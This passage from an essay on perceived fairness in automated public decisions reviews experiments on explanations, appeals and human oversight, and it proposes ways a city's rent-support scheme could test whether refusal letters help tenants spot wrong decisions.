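| Consistency | The city uses the same procedure for everyone. | Repeat runs; differences between caseworkers |
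| Lack of bias | The city decided without prejudice. | Error rates for each group |
| Accuracy | The city used correct facts about me. | Sampled records against source documents |
| Correctability | I could get a wrong decision changed. | How often and how fast appeals succeed |
| Ethics | The way the city decided was morally acceptable. | A privacy review |
| Information | The reasons I received fit my own case. | Whether changing the facts in the letter changes the result |

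A tenant's rating can easily differ from the result of the city's own check, because she sees only her own letter. In Yurrita and colleagues' experiment, people who read an explanation of a bank's decision rated the bank's procedure as more consistent, even though the explanation did not change how the bank decided.

People also struggle to separate the process from the result. Henning and Langenbach asked one question about each, and the two ratings correlated at 0.88. A single question about procedure is therefore hard to interpret, and the city should use several.

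### How much the result matters

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, measured how strongly the result affects these ratings. They told each of 929 people in Germany that an AI system would allocate work tasks, working-time models, garden plots and kindergarten places among her and 40 others. The others didn't exist, and the researchers decided at random in which two of the four allocations each person got what she had asked for.

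Getting the preferred option raised ratings of distributive fairness by 1.44 points on a five-point scale and ratings of procedural fairness by 0.83 points, although the process was the same. In a related experiment with 329 participants, Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, found that people's views of how a university allocated course topics depended on whether they liked their topic, not on whether they believed a lecturer or an AI had made the choice.

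This can mislead any deployer that tracks satisfaction over time. If the city got a bigger budget and approved 70% of tenants instead of 40%, its average rating for procedure would rise by about a quarter of a point (0.3 × 0.83) even if the procedure hadn't improved. The city should report the ratings of approved and refused tenants separately.

The 929 participants also saw one of three levels of information before each result: nothing, a short list of the factors considered, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The researchers expected the short list to work best, but they found strong evidence that the level of information made no difference to perceived fairness, trust or acceptance. However, even the longest account covered only how the system worked in general, not why a particular participant had missed out.

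### Reasons about the person

Henning and Langenbach tested that kind of reason on 4,250 people, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read three official decisions, about an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's programme. Half saw letters with a human signature, and half saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters gave one of five kinds of reasons:

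- none;
- an empty statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations;
- the general rule;
- the rule and the cause of this particular decision;
- the rule and a counterfactual.

The table shows how much each kind raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reasons.

| Reasons | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty statement | +0.39 | +0.30 |
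| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Rule and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |

Participants rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones throughout, but the gap narrowed when the letter gave individual reasons. It was more than 0.47 points with the first three kinds of letter and about 0.2 with the last two. It nearly disappeared for university admission but remained at about 0.3 for daycare.

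These results fit the null result of Esch and colleagues fairly well, since the general rule had much less effect than reasons about the individual case. The city's vague letter resembles the empty statement, and its specific letter combines the last two kinds. If the city's tenants reacted like the German participants, the specific letter would score 0.4 to 0.9 points higher, depending on how automated they thought the decision was.

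The most worrying result in the table is that people rated decisions as fairer when given the empty statement, which told them nothing. When a human decided university admissions, the empty statement even raised ratings more than the actual rule did, and about as much as individual reasons. A university that looked only at these ratings would therefore have little reason to replace a stock phrase with a real explanation.

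Giving individual reasons may help more when software makes the decision, because people suspect software of ignoring what makes them different. David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon tested this idea in 2020, in four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants judged personnel decisions by an algorithm as less fair than identical decisions by a human, because they thought the algorithm reduced people to numbers and left out qualitative information and context. A letter that mentions the tenant's own lease and payslips shows that a person or a system looked at them. But it won't satisfy a tenant whose best argument was about her illness unless it also explains how the city considered that argument.

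Seeing how a result came about can also make people less satisfied with it. In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues studied a tool that divides goods among the members of a group. Explaining the tool's general standards of fairness did not raise perceived fairness, and explaining the particular division raised it for some people and lowered it for others. Letting the group adjust the division together consistently raised perceived fairness. Henning and Langenbach cite the study as evidence that more detail helps, while Esch and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations don't necessarily help. Tenants can't divide the city's budget among themselves, so the closest equivalent for them is a say in setting the criteria.

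### Explanations, appeals and human reviewers

Yurrita and colleagues varied several features of a procedure at once. Their 267 participants read about Kim, who had applied online for a loan and been refused. The story came in 24 versions, which differed in four ways:

- The bank either explained the weight of each fact and what would have led to approval, or did not.
- The decision was fully automated, or an employee checked cases in which the software had low confidence.
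- Kim could not appeal, could object and send new information, or could ask a different human to decide again.
- The loan was for a house or a holiday.

The researchers report effects as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a feature accounts for once the other features' effects are set aside. Explanations accounted for 22% of the variation in informational fairness, and the right to appeal accounted for 14% of the variation in procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The purpose of the loan didn't change these results.

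The effect of appeals is partly built into the questionnaire. One of the seven items on procedure measures correctability, and people who have just read that Kim can appeal will naturally agree with it. The right to appeal accounted for 46% of the variation in that item. Ratings of voice also rose, but participants still thought that Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the ratings went from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with an objection and −0.65 with a new human decision.

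The finding on human oversight seems to contradict other studies. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like human decisions. Henning and Langenbach cite *Fair governance with humans and machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) as evidence that more human oversight of automated public decisions can make them seem fairer. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued human involvement above every other safeguard.

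I suspect two differences in design explain most of this. The employee at Kim's bank looked only at cases where the software was unsure, so participants couldn't be sure that anyone had looked at Kim's. Each participant also read only one version of the story, whereas the job seekers chose between procedures. People who clearly prefer a human when offered the choice may not miss one when nobody mentions that option. The city's caseworkers decide every application, so the city's procedure is closer to the hybrid judges' than to the bank's.

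### What people ask for when the questions are open

A questionnaire covers only what its writers thought to ask, so the city should let affected people influence the questions as well as answer them. Yurrita and colleagues did some of this before their main experiment, when they showed 58 people five kinds of explanation and asked what they would want to contest. Nearly half (28) named the facts behind the decision or the weights given to them, and ten named the use of AI itself. Overall, 43% preferred the explanation that combined the weights with a counterfactual. This was the most popular choice, so the researchers used it in the experiment.

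The main study ended with two optional questions, which asked what information participants would have liked and what would have made the process fairer. Of the 133 people who had received no explanation, 115 wanted detailed reasons. Of the 134 who had received one, 51 wanted to know more about the process and the system, while 23 worried that more information would be hard to understand. Across all versions, including those where the bank already involved a human, 75 people asked for more human involvement. But 47 valued the speed of an automated process, and 44 discussed the pros and cons of applying one standard to everyone.

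The usual seven items do not cover several of these requests. The city could add statements about speed ("The city decided soon enough for me to make other plans") and human contact ("I could talk to someone who understood my case"). It could draft these with a dozen tenants, including some it refused, and ask them to explain each statement in their own words. If half of them take "procedure" to mean "result", the item needs rewriting.

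### Does procedure matter most to people who lose?

Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review found that the procedure usually matters more to people who get a bad result. Suppose refused tenants rate the city at 2.0 after a poor procedure and 3.0 after a good one, while approved tenants rate it at 4.0 and 4.2. The good procedure raises refused tenants' ratings by 1.0 point and approved tenants' by only 0.2. In this example, the result also matters less when the procedure is good, since the gap between approved and refused tenants shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.2.

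One explanation Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss is that bad and unexpected events make people look for information. A tenant who is refused money wants to know why, so what she learns about the procedure affects her more than it affects a tenant who gets the money and has no reason to ask how the city decided. They also describe experiments in which the procedure had more influence on people who learned about it before they learned the result. This is a reason to describe the procedure on the application form as well as in the refusal letter.

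Some studies found no such interaction, and a few found the opposite on certain measures. The interaction also reversed for self-esteem in four samples. A bad result hurt it more when the procedure was fair, probably because people could not blame the procedure. These samples involved exams and hiring, where a rejection reflects on a person's ability, so the effect may be weaker for rent support.

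The newer experiments on AI hardly test the theory. Only Esch and colleagues' 2025 study varied both the result and the information about the process, and it found strong evidence against an interaction between them. But the information barely affected anyone's ratings, so there was little effect for a bad result to strengthen. The loan experiment shows that appeals matter to people considering a bad result, but because everyone in it read about a refusal, it can't show whether appeals matter less after a good one.

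The city could test this with its own tenants by sending approved and refused tenants either a brief or a detailed account of how it decided. If ratings typically vary by about one point, it would need roughly 200 answers in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting that the detailed account raises refused tenants' ratings by 0.4 points more than approved tenants' ratings.

### When an explanation wins acceptance

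If what people learn about a procedure most affects those who lose, they are also the easiest to reassure. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes an experiment in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

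On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 for people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 for those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers think trust rose mostly because people felt respected, taking the explanation as a sign that the court cared whether they understood.

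The press release presents this as good news for courts, and it would be if the people who gave up their appeals had no case. But the figures it reports don't distinguish correct rulings from wrong ones, and an explanation that makes people feel respected could discourage appeals against both equally. In the rent-support scheme, some of the 100 tenants who exposed the faulty income match might have accepted their refusals if the letter had been warmer.

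People who know little about AI may be especially easy to reassure. In an exploratory analysis, Yurrita and colleagues found that explanations raised ratings of informational fairness most among participants who reported low knowledge of AI. This could mean that the explanations gave these participants information they lacked, or that they were less able to judge the explanations. The city can't determine which from ratings alone.

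### A test with sound and faulty decisions

To find out, the city has to show people some wrong decisions and see whether they notice. It can take 20 correct and 20 faulty refusals from the worked cases and ask volunteers to imagine being the tenant. Each volunteer reads the tenant's lease and payslips and one of three versions of the refusal letter, then says how fair the procedure was, whether the decision was correct, and whether they would appeal.

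The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Letter | Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | Would appeal a sound refusal | Would appeal a faulty refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 2.9 | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Polite and vague | 3.9 | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Specific | 4.0 | 25% | 75% | 50 points |

People rate the two letters that give reasons as almost equally fair, but only the specific one helps them tell a faulty decision from a sound one. The last column matters most. Each percentage is based on 200 answers, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 10 points.

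Suppose the city refuses 5,000 tenants a year and 400 of those refusals are wrong. If tenants did what the volunteers said they would, changing from no reasons to the vague letter would cut appeals from 3,008 to 2,008. Appeals from wrongly refused tenants would fall from 248 to 168, but the city might still be pleased, because ratings would rise and total appeals would fall by a third. The specific letter would cut total appeals further, to 1,450, but raise appeals from wrongly refused tenants to 300.

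The faulty cases should include several kinds of mistake, and the city should report the results for each kind separately. A specific letter makes it easy for tenants to notice that a refusal was based on a stranger's income. It helps much less if the tool based the refusal on something the letter doesn't mention, and hardly at all if the city approved a neighbour with the same figures. For those two kinds of mistake, a small difference in the last column means that the city needs audits, because no letter will enable tenants to find them. Some of the faulty refusals should also come with fluent but false reasons written by a language model, since tenants are most likely to accept these when they shouldn't.

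Volunteers have nothing at stake, and people don't always do what they say they would. To study real tenants without wrongly refusing anyone on purpose, the city can randomly choose between two adequate letters for the refusals it makes anyway. Caseworkers would then recheck 500 refusals for each letter, whether or not the tenant appealed, and count how many of the wrongly refused tenants had appealed. If 8% of the refusals were wrong, there would be only about 40 such tenants per letter, enough to detect a large difference in appeal rates but not a small one. The city would approve each wrongly refused tenant as soon as it found the error, including those whom the letter had convinced to accept the refusal.
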